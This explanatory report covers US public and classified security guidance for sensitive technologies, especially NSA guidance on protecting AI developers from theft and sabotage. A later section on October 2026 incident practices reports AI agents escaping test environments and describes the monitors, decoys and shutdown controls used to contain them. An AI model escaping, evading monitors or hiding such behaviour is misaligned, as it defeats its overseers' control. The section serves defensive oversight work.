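# Public and Classified Security Guidance: How Two-Track Standards for Sensitive Technologies Work

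## What two-track security guidance is and the secrecy rules behind it

Two-track security guidance has two parts on the same subject, one that a government publishes and one that it classifies or restricts to a much smaller readership. US agencies have issued such guidance for nuclear plants, federal office buildings, pipelines, weapons contractors, ciphers and the radio signals that leak from computers, and they now do so for companies that train artificial intelligence models. Officials usually publish what to protect and how, but they may restrict details of the attacker, the tests a product must pass, the reasons for the advice or, in some cases, the instructions themselves.

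The yearly budget law for the U.S. intelligence agencies is about the clearest example of a public text paired with a classified one. Section 6101 of the intelligence division of the U.S. Congress' *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025) authorises funds for the government's intelligence activities but names no sum. Section 6102 places the sums in a separate "classified Schedule of Authorizations", which goes to the two appropriations committees and the President. The President gives the agencies suitable portions of the schedule and may not publish any of it, except under a 2007 disclosure law, where necessary to carry out the budget, or where another law requires it.

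The House and Senate intelligence committees wrote in the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Joint Explanatory Statement to Accompany the Intelligence Authorization Act* that the Schedule "has the status of law". It is part of a longer classified annex that also describes the scope and intent of the committees' decisions and overrides the classified directions each committee had written earlier. Outsiders see very little of this. The Act gives public figures of $678,853,000 for the Director of National Intelligence's management account, which also receives classified amounts, and $514 million for the CIA retirement fund. Together these come to about $1.2 billion, compared with a total request of $81.9 billion, which the Director had to disclose, according to the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 2342, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025).

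This law works tolerably well even though almost nobody may read it, because the people who have to follow it can. The agencies that spend the money have budget officers with clearances. Security guidance for private companies lacks this advantage. Section 6601 of the same statute, on artificial intelligence security guidance, concerns firms whose engineers mostly cannot read classified documents because of a handful of secrecy rules.

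### Classified information and Restricted Data

Most official secrecy in the United States rests on a presidential order. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start*, Lauren Harper says the system is governed "almost exclusively" by presidential order, with nuclear weapons information the notable exception. The Congressional Research Service (2026), which briefs members of Congress, also lists public laws and administrative directives as sources of the rules.

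President Obama's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) sets out the main secrecy rules. Officials mark information Confidential if they could reasonably expect its unauthorised release to damage national security, Secret if they could expect serious damage, and Top Secret if they could expect "exceptionally grave" damage. They must be able to identify or describe the damage. If they have significant doubt about the level, they must choose the lower one, and if they have significant doubt about whether to classify the information at all, they must not classify it.

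The order applies only to information that the US government owns, controls or produces, or that others produce for it. It does not cover what a private laboratory discovers with its own money and keeps to itself, however dangerous. The information must also concern one of eight listed subjects, which include intelligence sources and methods, cryptology, programmes for safeguarding nuclear materials, and the "vulnerabilities or capabilities" of systems and infrastructure. Threat reports and methods of attack, the usual contents of a classified annex, fall easily within these subjects.

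People who write annexes rarely make new decisions about what is secret. Anyone who copies or paraphrases classified material must carry over its markings, which the order calls derivative classification. Harper reports 58,501 original decisions and 49 million derivative ones in 2017, the last year with government-wide figures.

The order makes a public text with a classified addendum the default when only a small portion of a document is classified. Section 1.6(g) requires officials to put that portion in the addendum "whenever practicable", or else to write a version for release at the lowest classification level possible. Information disclosed without authorisation stays classified until someone with authority declassifies it.

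Nuclear information has a separate law, the Atomic Energy Act of 1954. Its category of Restricted Data covers all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, on the production of special nuclear material (chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium), and on the use of that material to produce energy, except data that officials have since removed from the category. The three classification levels have the same names as under the order. Unlike under the order, new information that fits the definition counts as classified until the Energy Department's Director of the Office of Classification has ruled on it, according to the regulations in *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018), published in the eCFR, the online edition of the federal rulebook. However, the regulations list subjects that officials presume to be unclassified, such as basic science and most civilian power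 reactor technology.

The Act also applies to people who have never worked for the government. Only the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy may declare privately generated information to be Restricted Data. The department must announce the decision in the Federal Register, the government's daily gazette, but need not reveal details. *Nuclear Secrecy* (2021), from the newsletter Secrecy News, called this policy "constitutionally questionable" and dated its latest use to 2001. One known case is SILEX, a process for enriching uranium. According to a correction in Secrecy News, the director of the department's classification office recalled at least one other. Executive Order 13526 gives officials no comparable power over, for example, an AI company's model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model.

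### Restricted but unclassified information

Agencies also withhold much unclassified information, but they may do so only where a law, regulation or government-wide policy requires or permits it. Since a 2010 executive order, this material has generally been called Controlled Unclassified Information, or CUI. Some kinds keep their older names, such as Safeguards Information, which covers the protection of nuclear plants, and Sensitive Security Information, which covers transport. Before the common programme, agencies made up their own markings, which caused confusion.

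This category suits two-track guidance because readers need no security clearance. The eCFR's *Controlled Unclassified Information (CUI)* (2016) requires only that sharing the information serve a "lawful Government purpose". An agency can therefore send a restricted document to a plant manager who is not cleared to see a Secret one. The definition excludes information in a company's own systems that did not come from the government and was not created for it.

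Contractors still often find it hard to work out which information counts as controlled unclassified information (CUI), according to the legal commentary *New ISOO Guidance Directs Federal Agencies To Provide More CUI Guidance* (Mondaq, 2026). In September 2026 the Information Security Oversight Office, the part of the National Archives that supervises both classification and CUI, told agencies to identify the controlled information in each contract and to give contractors a way to challenge the label. Its notices apply to agencies, so a contractor that isn't told which information is controlled has not broken them and has to ask its agency.

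### Clearances and need to know

Under Executive Order 13526, a person may see classified information only if an agency has found them eligible, they have signed a nondisclosure agreement, and officials have accepted that they have a need to know. The eligibility finding is what people usually call a security clearance. The GAO (2025), Congress's audit office, says the vetting behind it helps ensure a trustworthy workforce.

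A person has a need to know only if they require the information "to perform or assist in a lawful and authorized governmental function", which is narrower than the everyday meaning of the phrase. A security chief who wants to learn which foreign service is trying to get into her company's servers has a good reason to ask, but it may not meet this test. The order does let agencies pass classified information to "U.S. entities", including private companies that serve as critical infrastructure, if the recipients meet the ordinary conditions. In an emergency, to meet an imminent threat to life or to defend the homeland, an agency head may also disclose it to people without a clearance.

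Companies also need a facility clearance, which the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (2023) defines as an administrative determination that a company is eligible for access to classified information. The agency runs the process for the Pentagon, and the company's key managers must obtain personal clearances as part of it. The company's access has to meet "a legitimate USG or foreign government need", according to the eCFR's *Entity eligibility determination for access to classified information*. *Can a Company Sponsor a Security Clearance?* points out that the regulation bars a contractor from applying for its own clearance, so a government customer or an already cleared prime contractor has to sponsor it.

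According to Cooley GO's law firm guide *Facility security clearance basics*, a company's need for a clearance in practice comes from a contract or the pursuit of one, and a standard Defense Department form attached to the contract records that need. The Department of Homeland Security runs a separate programme for critical infrastructure. A firm that sells nothing secret to the government and falls outside that programme has no ordinary way to get a clearance, even if foreign spies are keenly interested in it.

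### How far a document binds a company

Officials and journalists use "guidance" loosely, for documents of very different legal force. Strictly speaking, guidance is advice that a company can ignore without breaking any law, although a customer or an insurer may later ask why it did.

A standard is a specification exact enough to check a system against. It binds a company only when a regulator or buyer writes it into a rule or contract. Special Publication 800-171, a set of security requirements for CUI on company systems, comes from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which has no power to make private firms follow it. The Pentagon has put requirements based on it into defence contracts since 2017. In June 2026 the council that writes the government's purchasing rules proposed doing the same for civilian agencies' contractors. They would have to meet the standard's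 third revision, report incidents within 72 hours of discovery and pass both duties down to subcontractors, according to a legal summary on Mondaq, *FAR Council Proposes Revised CUI Safeguarding And Incident-Reporting Framework* (2026). By October the rules were close to final, Starks (2026) reported in *Major rules for federal contractors handling sensitive data*. A standard can also bind a company without outside checks, as when the Pentagon suspended its requirement for outside assessments in July 2026 but left the underlying duties in place.

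A rule, or regulation, binds everyone in the class it describes, whether or not they have a contract. An agency adopts it under a statute, normally after publishing a draft and taking comments. An order binds the recipients to whom an official addresses it, and officials can often issue one quickly and without publishing it.

Executive orders cause confusion here because they direct the executive branch and affect companies only through what agencies do next. For example, Executive Order 14409, the June 2026 order on AI security, calls on agencies to build a framework that AI developers may join voluntarily, and it excludes any mandatory licence or permit, according to Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*.

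It is hard to keep a document secret when it binds a large and open-ended class of people. The National Archives' CUI regulation incorporates several NIST standards by reference. To enforce a newer edition, the Archives must publish a notice, and the text must be available to the public. Secrecy is much less of a problem inside government, because agencies have cleared staff who can read a directive at whatever level it is classified. In June 2026 President Trump re-established a committee that sets security requirements for national security systems. He also confirmed the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) as the official who issues emergency directives to the agencies that run those systems (ExecutiveGov, *Trump Releases National Security Systems Cybersecurity Policy*, 2026).

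### What officials keep secret

The secret part of a two-track document can be any of four things, and sometimes it is more than one.

- The threat: a nuclear plant's duty to defend itself against a set kind of attacker is public, but the attacker's numbers and weapons are not, and federal buildings work in a similar way.
- The test: equipment that leaks electronic signals, smart cards and now frontier AI models receive a public rating or label after an evaluation whose details stay secret.
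- The reasons: in cryptography the NSA has influenced published ciphers without explaining the design choices.
- The rule itself: pipeline and airport operators have received security orders that they must obey and may not publish.

The Schedule of Authorizations belongs with the pipeline orders because its secret part is the operative text. Which part is secret matters a great deal to outsiders. An engineer can fully follow a cipher standard, and attack it to look for flaws, without learning why its designers chose a particular constant. A developer facing a secret test can build and submit a product but cannot be sure beforehand that it will pass. If the rule is secret, an outsider cannot tell whether a company is complying.

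### Why agencies write for the public at all

Guidance written only for cleared readers would miss most of the people who protect sensitive technologies, though it would be simpler for an agency to produce and in one sense safer. Private companies run most of the power plants, pipelines and data centres that need protection. Slightly more than 4 million people held clearances in fiscal 2016, down from a peak of 5.1 million in 2013, according to POGO's *Government security clearances continue to drop, backlogs remain*. That is roughly one American worker in forty, and the count includes the government's own employees. Newer figures are scarce. The recruitment site ClearanceJobs lists a 2019 report as the latest public one.

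Clearances also require a sponsor, so they are concentrated in agencies and their contractors. A gas utility or an AI start-up may have a first-rate security team in which nobody can lawfully read the classified annex, and the same is probably true of the firms that supply its locks, servers and software. All of them can use a public document as soon as it is published.

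## Current US guidance for protecting AI developers from theft and sabotage

Congress has ordered the NSA to write guidance on protecting artificial intelligence from theft by foreign states. As of early December 2026, no guidance issued under that order is publicly known. American AI developers do have public documents from government agencies, but most of these were written for organisations that use AI rather than build it. Developers have also been offered private help, though few details of the offer have been published.

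An AI company's model weights are the obvious target for thieves, because whoever copies them has the model without paying to train it. A rival would also gain a lot from knowing how the company trains its models. Or it could put huge numbers of questions to the company's public chatbot and train its own model on the answers, a technique known as distillation. A saboteur would corrupt the model, for example by tampering with the training data.

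### From the playbook bill to section 6601

The first attempt at a law was H.R. 3919, the US Congress' *Advanced AI Security Readiness Act* (2025), which Representative Darin LaHood introduced in June 2025. It would have required the NSA director, through the agency's AI Security Center, to produce an "AI Security Playbook" for protecting AI with capabilities that, in the director's judgement, would gravely threaten national security if stolen. The bill's examples were systems that match or beat human experts in fields such as biological weapons, hacking, persuasion and self-improvement. Its broad definition of theft covered weights, architectures and "core algorithmic insights", whether taken by hackers, by insiders or through misuse of public interfaces.

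Three of the playbook's five required parts covered the weak points of AI data centres and developers, the information that would help a thief most, and strategies for detecting, preventing and responding to attacks. The other two went much further. The director had to identify any levels of security that would need "substantial involvement" by the government in building or overseeing advanced AI. He then had to analyse what that involvement would look like, including a hypothetical project to build such systems in a "highly secure governmental environment" with vetted staff and counterintelligence measures. Under a clause perhaps added to ease concerns, the request to identify these levels did not authorise any regulation.

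The bill allowed a classified annex to the playbook for detailed methods and intelligence assessments, but required an unclassified portion with general guidelines that officials could pass to private companies. A final report to the two intelligence committees, due 270 days after enactment, had to include both an unclassified version suitable for companies and a "publicly available version". The bill listed these separately, so its drafters may have expected some unclassified material to reach only selected readers, as controlled unclassified information does.

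The bill also required the director to review companies' own security and risk documents, interview experts, hold roundtables and visit the places where developers build AI. He had to work with a federally funded research centre that had studied how to protect models from states, a description that fits RAND, the think tank known for its scale of security levels for model weights. The bill exempted all this from the law on federal advisory committees, which normally requires open meetings, so companies could have discussed their weaknesses in private.

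Senators Todd Young and Mark Kelly introduced a Senate version in November 2025, as FedScoop reported. A month later the US defence act for fiscal 2026 became law, and its section 6601 covers the same subject much more briefly. It gives the AI Security Center the additional job of developing guidance to defend AI from theft by "nation-state adversaries" (*FY2026 NDAA, Section 6601*, 2025, in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws).

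| | H.R. 3919 (bill) | Section 6601 (law) |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers | States and "other highly resourced actors" | States only |
| Harm | Theft | Theft and sabotage |
| Technology | AI whose theft the director judges a grave threat | "Advanced" AI, which the section does not define |
| Weak points to identify | Those of AI data centres and developers | Those of the technology, its supply chain and its life cycle |
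| Unclassified part | Compulsory | Optional |
| Classified part | Optional annex | Optional, and may be the whole |
| Work with developers | Compulsory | Optional |
| Government-run development | Director must analyse it | Not mentioned |
| Deadline | Reports after 90 and 270 days | None |

Section 6601 is weaker than the bill in some respects, but it covers more. The bill addressed only theft, while Section 6601 also addresses sabotage, which a foreign intelligence service may attempt if it can't steal a model. The section also sensibly adds the supply chain, since attackers can reach a developer through its chips, software libraries or data suppliers. The director may also lend computing resources to the companies and researchers he works with. The sentence creating the duty mentions only theft, and sabotage first appears in the list of things the director must consider. Even so, guidance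 that ignored sabotage would not meet the section's terms.

### What discretion the law gives the NSA

The largest change concerns the form of the guidance. The director "shall publish" it, to share with agencies, research bodies and companies "as determined appropriate by the Director, at unclassified or classified levels". The "or" lets him issue a public booklet with a classified annex, a public booklet alone, or a single Secret document for readers he has picked. An objection that nobody "publishes" a Secret document in the ordinary sense would probably fail, because Congress put "classified" in the same sentence.

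Executive Order 13526 narrows this choice a little by favouring a separate addendum for the classified parts, which is roughly the format that H.R. 3919 required. However, the order does not require the NSA to send anyone a copy, and it is less useful if most of the text draws on intelligence reports.

The director has also gained control over the timing. The bill's 270-day limit would have made the final report due on 14 September 2026, but section 6601 dropped that limit, so the agency can take another year without missing a deadline. The section doesn't require the agency to explain a delay in a report to Congress, though the intelligence committees can still ask about it at a hearing.

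Consultation is now voluntary for both the NSA and AI companies, so the NSA could write the whole document without visiting one. That seems unlikely, because the companies have much of the relevant knowledge, such as where copies of the weights are stored during a training run and who can access them. The law also lets the agency decide which companies count as developers of advanced AI. A small laboratory may not know whether the guidance is meant for it until the guidance is issued, or even then if the issued version is classified.

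There is a reasonable case for giving the agency this freedom. The most useful advice may come from watching a foreign intelligence service at work, and a compulsory public version could contain little but platitudes. A fixed deadline can also lead to a poor document. But H.R. 3919 already let the director put every sensitive detail in an annex. It only prevented him from giving the public nothing, and it is hard to see why the NSA needs that option. A company without a facility clearance gets no benefit from a classified document, and section 6601 does not guarantee an unclassified one.

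### Whether the NSA has issued the guidance

No public guidance under section 6601 has surfaced, nor has any public acknowledgement of classified guidance. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026), an April briefing for members of Congress, described the duty but mentioned no document that fulfilled it. In November 2026, the page for the responsible office, NSA's *Super Intelligence Security Center*, did not mention one either. The office was called the AI Security Center until this autumn, when an executive order directed agencies to use "super intelligence", or SI, in place of "artificial intelligence".

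A classified edition could exist without public knowledge, because Section 6601 does not require the director to announce one and a company that received a copy could not discuss it freely. Developers who have heard nothing cannot tell whether the guidance is late or the NSA has sent it only to other companies.

The centre's description of its mission gives some reason to doubt that commercial developers are its first priority. The centre promotes secure AI within the defence industry and national security systems, meaning the government's military, intelligence and classified networks. A company that trains a leading model and sells it mainly to consumers is neither a national security system nor, in the usual sense, a defence contractor. The centre does, however, also promise to work with industry and academia to defend "the Nation's SI".

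### What the fiscal 2027 intelligence bill would add

The next intelligence bill, S. 4615, would set up a separate channel for sharing secrets, but it would not give section 6601 a deadline or a compulsory public version. According to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), section 701 creates a three-year pilot programme in which the NSA's centre shares intelligence with "frontier" AI developers. Under the bill's narrower text, a participant must develop, deploy or operate AI models or essential infrastructure and must also provide that service to an intelligence agency or the Defense Department, so a frontier developer with no such customer would not qualify. The participant must also be "a United States citizen", which is an unusual requirement for a company.

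The intelligence offered would include signs that an attacker has broken into a developer's network, as well as information about attempts to extract a model's abilities without permission and sabotage of training data, software libraries or computing systems. The NSA would have to write procedures for making the material usable at lower classification levels. The bill suggests classified annexes where necessary and tear lines, which are markers in a report below which analysts have rewritten the text for wider sharing.

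Companies could use what they learn only to counter malicious foreign activity, and could pass it on only to other participants or intelligence agencies unless the director agreed otherwise. A developer might learn that spies were targeting a supplier and need the director's permission to warn it. Information that companies give the government would be exempt from public records requests.

Section 701 also bars the programme from setting "standards, requirements, or best practices" for AI development. A company could learn from the pilot who is attacking it and how, but advice on what to build in response would have to come from elsewhere. Section 6601 is the natural place for that advice, and the two would complement each other if both existed.

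Section 704 comes closer to guidance. It would have the centre run a subsidised test-bed where outside researchers could examine commercial models before release, with the vendors' consent. The director would share what he learned with vendors as voluntary guidance. He could limit researchers' publications only as far as necessary to protect classified or proprietary information, so this part of the bill favours openness. Apparently through a drafting error, the section as reported gives its test-bed the same paragraph number that section 6601 gave the guidance duty, and leaves the older cross-references pointing to the wrong provision.

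### The public information sheets

The NSA opened its AI Security Center in September 2023 and published the centre's first information sheet, on deploying AI systems securely, in April 2024. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reported that the sheet was for owners of national security systems and defence companies that were installing AI "developed by an external entity". It covers what these customers should do after an AI developer has supplied the system. Developers that run their own models for customers can use some of its advice, but it was not written for them.

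At the time, the centre planned further sheets on topics including data security, model security, identity management, testing, and incident response and recovery, according to Industrial Cyber's *New NSA guidance identifies need to update AI systems*. The NSA, the FBI, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and foreign partners published the next sheet, on data security, in May 2025. It is for defence companies, federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure, according to CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025).

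The data sheet is more useful to developers than its readership suggests, because it covers the data used to train AI as well as to run it. HSToday, a homeland security news site, lists the sheet's three subjects as the data supply chain, maliciously modified data and data drift, and the agencies offer countermeasures for each. Drift is a gradual mismatch between the data a system was trained on and the data it now receives, so it concerns reliability more than attack. The first two subjects bear on sabotage, because a developer that follows the advice will pay more attention to where its training data came from and whether anyone has altered it. The sheet is much less relevant to the theft of a finished model.

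In December 2025 the NSA joined allied agencies in publishing principles for using AI in operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment such as pumps and turbines. A later guidance sheet on AI supply chains is more relevant to AI developers. According to TechInformed, the risks it describes correspond to entries in two public catalogues of attacks on AI, NIST's taxonomy of adversarial machine learning and MITRE ATLAS. The agencies said that ordinary supply-chain security still applies and that the sheet was not meant to stand alone.

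On 30 April 2026 the agencies issued guidance on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own by using other software. *US, Allies Issue Joint Guidance on Agentic AI System Security* (Edwards, 2026) lists the five kinds of risk it identifies: privilege, design and configuration, behaviour, structure and accountability. The guidance covers designing and developing agents, managing other firms' components, deployment and operation. It advises organisations to introduce agents gradually, keep reassessing the threats and make sure that humans oversee the results. The NSA addressed its announcement to organisations that use agentic services, including those in the defence sector. The design and development parts also apply to companies that build agents, but a frontier developer's security team has probably long since moved beyond such general advice.

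In November 2023, CISA and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre published joint guidelines on secure AI development, aimed mainly at providers of AI systems. The guidelines cover design, development, deployment and operation, and CISA (2023) stressed that they apply to all types of AI, not only frontier models. The same text therefore has to serve both a start-up that builds a chatbot on someone else's model and a company whose weights a foreign intelligence service would like to steal. It is a decent checklist for the start-up but only a minimum for the second company.

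NIST has since drafted more specialised guidance, Special Publication 800-239, for the data centres in which companies train and run AI. The draft sets out a reference architecture, analyses the threats and the gaps in existing security, and recommends measures for access, management, computation and storage. Mondaq's *A New Framework For AI Data Center Security*, a legal commentary, notes that the draft makes security a shared responsibility of data centre operators, their tenants and model owners, with most of the emphasis on the operators. NIST took comments until 25 September 2026. The draft is voluntary, although the commentary expects parts of the final version to be incorporated into government contracts, as earlier NIST publications have been.

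Of the public documents, this draft comes closest to what section 6601 is supposed to cover, because it deals with data centres, where a thief would find model weights. But it focuses on the computing environment, and stopping an insider from stealing a company's training methods requires different defences.

### The ten practices of October 2026

The most concrete public guidance for frontier developers mainly concerns incidents involving AI agents, rather than theft or sabotage. On 16 October 2026, NIST, the NSA and CISA published ten practices for handling incidents while training and evaluating these agents. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that they followed a summer in which several leading companies said their models had escaped from test environments. The practices are meant for organisations that train or test highly capable agents,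 particularly unreleased ones with reduced safeguards. This small group includes the companies that section 6601 should be helping.

The agencies define a "control incident" as an agent taking significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's rules or security measures. *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, a National Law Review article by lawyers at Epstein Becker Green, explains that an action does not count as uninstructed if the operator or "any adversarial source" directed it. The practices address problems that originate with the AI itself. If a foreign hacker hides commands in a web page and an agent obeys them, the agencies treat the agent as instructed, and the event is primarily an ordinary cyberattack.

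Under the guidance, operators should prepare for a run by giving agents only the access they need, using disposable infrastructure, and allowing network connections only to approved addresses through a monitored gateway. They should assume that agents will often find and exploit mistakes in the setup. Senior leaders should be satisfied with the level of risk before a training run, test or deployment begins. During the run, operators should monitor the model, the software around it, the host computers and the network, and keep agents away from the monitors and logs. They should also plant "canaries", decoys that reveal when an agent has gone somewhere it should not.

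If something goes wrong, the systems should automatically shut down the agents involved and pause similar ones. Staff should revoke any passwords or keys that the agents obtained, preserve the weights and logs, and have humans check the main facts. Any other models used in the investigation should come from a different family. Operators should not restart until they have confirmed that the strengthened controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying it.

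If the incident happened in training, the recovery should not reinforce the behaviour or teach the model to hide it better. This advice has little relevance to ordinary computer security, where malicious software doesn't learn from being caught.

Some of these measures would also hinder thieves. The agencies single out channels through which an agent could copy model weights, and a tightly monitored gateway makes it harder for anyone to move a very large file out of the building. But the ten practices are not a plan for vetting engineers, protecting a data centre from physical intrusion or resisting a foreign service that has months to prepare, and a company could follow all of them and still lose its weights to an employee with legitimate access.

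The last three practices deal with reporting. Companies should warn anyone whose systems an agent compromised, meet their legal duties, and then voluntarily tell the AI centres at NIST and the NSA about incidents and near misses. They should also tell the public where appropriate. The NSA may learn a lot from these reports about how frontier developers secure their systems, which it needs to know for the section 6601 guidance.

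The practices are voluntary, and the agencies say they are not legal advice. Lawyers at Epstein Becker Green still expect courts, insurers and customers to use them when judging whether a company acted reasonably. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* reported that members of a NIST industry consortium had commented on the text, so some of the companies that may be judged by the practices probably had a say in them. I have found no sign of a classified companion document.

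### Classified annexes and private offers

The non-public track starts with instructions to officials. President Biden's October 2024 memorandum on AI and national security (National Security Memorandum 25) had a classified annex. The White House's stated aims in the public text were to strengthen and protect the American "AI ecosystem" and improve the security of AI developed in the United States. Developers could read these aims, but not any related instructions to agencies in the annex.

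On 5 June 2026, President Trump replaced the memorandum with the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). It rescinds the earlier memorandum "and associated guidance", which presumably includes the annex, and calls for a new classified annex within 90 days (by 3 September). It describes the new annex's purpose only as "to address sensitive national security issues". The new memorandum is addressed to fifteen senior officials. A company would probably notice the annex only indirectly, through what agency staff offer it or ask of it.

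The offers themselves are partly public. Section 4(c) of NSPM-11 told the Defense and Energy secretaries, the Director of National Intelligence and the NSA director to develop partnerships within 120 days with "willing private-sector companies" to protect the most advanced American AI, including from distillation. Government Executive's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026) described the aim as guarding frontier models and their data centres from foreign adversaries. Officials may offer companies:

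- threat intelligence, and exercises in which government and company staff attack AI systems together to find weaknesses
- help with vetting personnel
- joint security research that companies could not do alone
- better physical and cyber security for data centres, and technical support like that which defence contractors receive

The help with vetting may be the hardest to get elsewhere, because an employer can check references and criminal records but cannot search intelligence files to see whether a foreign service has been cultivating one of its engineers. The memorandum does not specify whether "assisting" means sponsoring clearances, running checks on a company's behalf or just giving advice, which would be very different services for both the company and the engineer.

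Section 4(c) also offers technical support on the defence industry's terms. This support does not obviously depend on holding a defence contract, and in that respect the section is more generous than the pilot in S. 4615. The support is also much less certain, because the partnerships "may include" it and a closing clause rules out any legally enforceable right to it.

Other parts of NSPM-11 affect developers that sell to the government. Agencies must ensure that no company can disable or materially change, without the government's knowledge and approval, an AI system on which national security staff depend. As far as the law permits, they must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. Agency heads can grant exceptions of up to a year, including for sharing threat intelligence, evidently so that the government can still warn a company about spies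 after a dispute with it.

NSPM-11 also orders two documents that could have both public and classified versions. One is a strategy with baseline AI security practices for the agencies' own systems. White House officials are to review it before publication. The other is a set of standard testing methods "at appropriate classification levels", to be published "where appropriate". Both were due within 120 days, by 3 October 2026. Developers have separate, voluntary arrangements for testing their models under Executive Order 14409 and agreements with NIST's AI centre.

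### What developers outside the United States receive

Developers outside the United States can download the same public documents as American ones, and in some cases their own government or a close ally has signed them. The cyber agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom signed the April 2026 sheet on agents alongside the NSA and CISA, and Australia's agency also backed the 2025 sheet on data. Joint guidance saves companies from reconciling several sets of national advice, but all five governments must agree to publish the text, which can't make it more specific.

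The private track is mostly closed to foreign developers. NSPM-11 concerns "America's" most advanced AI, and the S. 4615 pilot would require participants to be US citizens and suppliers of American agencies. However, Section 6601 does not limit its "private sector entities" to American ones, so the NSA director could in principle share unclassified guidance directly with a foreign company. It is also not always clear whether a company is foreign. Google DeepMind, which is based in London and has an American parent, is one of three companies that signed testing agreements with NIST's AI centre in May 2026. Edwards (2026), in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*, reported that these agreements allow testing in classified settings.

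Foreign developers can get classified US information only through their own governments. NSPM-11 directs the Secretary of State to plan how to share findings about threatening foreign AI with allies and partners "as appropriate". A French developer that wants to know who is trying to steal its weights will have to ask the French government, which may not have received that information from the United States.

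## How agencies decide what is published and what is withheld

Agencies seldom make a single decision about how secret a whole document should be. The NSA guidance that section 6601 requires would probably draw on many intelligence reports whose contents officials have already classified piece by piece. The NSA has to follow those decisions when it works out how much it can tell AI developers.

### From the first decision to the finished text

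The process begins with original classification, an official's first finding that a piece of information needs protection. Only the President, the Vice President, agency heads and officials authorized in writing can make this finding. Nineteen agencies reported 1,661 delegations of this authority in fiscal 2024, 694 of them for Top Secret, according to the Information Security Oversight Office's *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States* (2025). At one agency, inspectors found several officials with this authority who had not used it in over a decade.

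Under Executive Order 13526, an official who classifies information must record the level, a short reason and a date or event that ends the secrecy. The usual limit is ten years, which the official can raise to 25 for more sensitive information. Facts that would identify a human source, and key design concepts of weapons of mass destruction, can stay secret for longer. A contractor who produces information that seems to need classifying must protect it and send it to the responsible agency, which has 30 days to decide whether to classify it. This rule could apply to an AI company that studies attacks on its own models under a government contract.

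Agencies write their decisions into classification guides, which list items of information and give each a classification level, a reason and an end date. A hypothetical NSA guide on threats to AI developers might treat the fact that foreign services try to steal model weights as unclassified, the name of the service behind a particular break-in as Secret, and how the agency identified that service as Top Secret. Someone drafting advice could look up each point instead of asking a senior official.

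In practice, guides are often less helpful. The Information Security Oversight Office reviewed nine from the Commerce and State departments and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, and found fault with eight. Three gave no specific reasons or left too much of the decision to the user. Another agency's guide met the rules, but none of the employees inspectors interviewed knew it existed.

Most authors work from guides and existing reports, which makes them derivative classifiers. They must list their sources and keep the longest secrecy period among them. A paragraph that combines one fact secret until 2031 with another secret until 2050 stays secret until 2050. An author who thinks a marking is wrong can't remove it, but the order encourages anyone who lawfully holds the information to challenge the marking. It also forbids retaliation and allows an appeal to an interagency panel. Engineers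 without clearances can't use this procedure, although they may need the information most.

Authors also mark each portion of a document, usually a paragraph, with its own classification level. Under the federal rules that CustomsMobile reprints, the document takes the highest level of any portion. A forty-page manual with one Secret paragraph is therefore a Secret manual, but an editor can use the markings to see which paragraphs could go into a public version. That version may still be withheld, because officials can classify a compilation of unclassified facts if together they reveal something new. A table of which AI developers lack which defences might be classified for this reason, even if each company had mentioned its own gap in public.

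Analysts can also rewrite the secret parts of a report for wider release, placing the new text below a "tear line." Suppose an intercepted call reveals that a foreign service paid a technician at a hosting firm to copy disks. The text below the tear line might warn that foreign services recruit technicians at hosting firms, without mentioning the call. *Tearline Production and Dissemination*, a 2012 directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, requires the rewritten text to agree with the original report. An agency generally has seven days to respond to a routine request for a tear line, and 24 hours if the threat is imminent. It must justify any refusal, and the requesting agency can appeal, ultimately to the Director.

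This procedure is for intelligence agencies, so an AI developer would have to persuade one to ask on its behalf. Analysts may also leave out counterintelligence information, so a developer may not learn who is trying to recruit its staff. But if raw threat reports identify a specific American target or a method of attack, the agency must issue an unclassified tear line with them and label the source's credibility "undetermined" or "potentially credible", the directive's terms.

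Before release, someone has to confirm that the public text contains nothing classified. If the authors want to publish a fact that is still classified, the order lets the official who classified it, that official's successor or a supervisor declassify it. Any of them may work at a different agency. According to Lauren Harper of the Knight First Amendment Institute, it is not unusual for the CIA to overrule the State Department's approval of a document for release. A joint advisory from three or four agencies creates more opportunities for such objections.

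### Reasons for withholding a passage

Of the reasons agencies give for withholding information, protecting a source or method is the one outsiders find easiest to accept and hardest to check. A sentence can expose a source without naming anyone. If only four people at a foreign ministry knew about a plan, publishing it puts all four under suspicion. Technical sources are also easily lost, because a target who learns that someone has been reading his messages will change how he sends them.

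An agency may also withhold a passage because it shows what the agency can do. Under Executive Order 14409, officials classify the tests used to decide whether an AI model's hacking ability makes it a covered frontier model. Hickok (2026) criticises this secrecy in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, but acknowledges that it stops adversaries from working out which attacks the government can detect.

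Other passages are withheld because they would show an attacker which defences are weak. That reason should no longer apply once the owner repairs the weakness, whereas a human source may need protection for life. The White House order presumes that unauthorised disclosure of information from foreign governments harms national security. The order also bars officials from classifying information to hide lawbreaking or mistakes, avoid embarrassment or restrain competition, but a reader who can't see the passage has little chance of spotting a violation.

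All these reasons concern the harm that release could do. The order's test for original classification doesn't require officials to consider how many defenders would benefit from reading the information, so an official can apply it correctly and still withhold information whose release would have improved security overall.

### Swire's model and Kerckhoffs's principle

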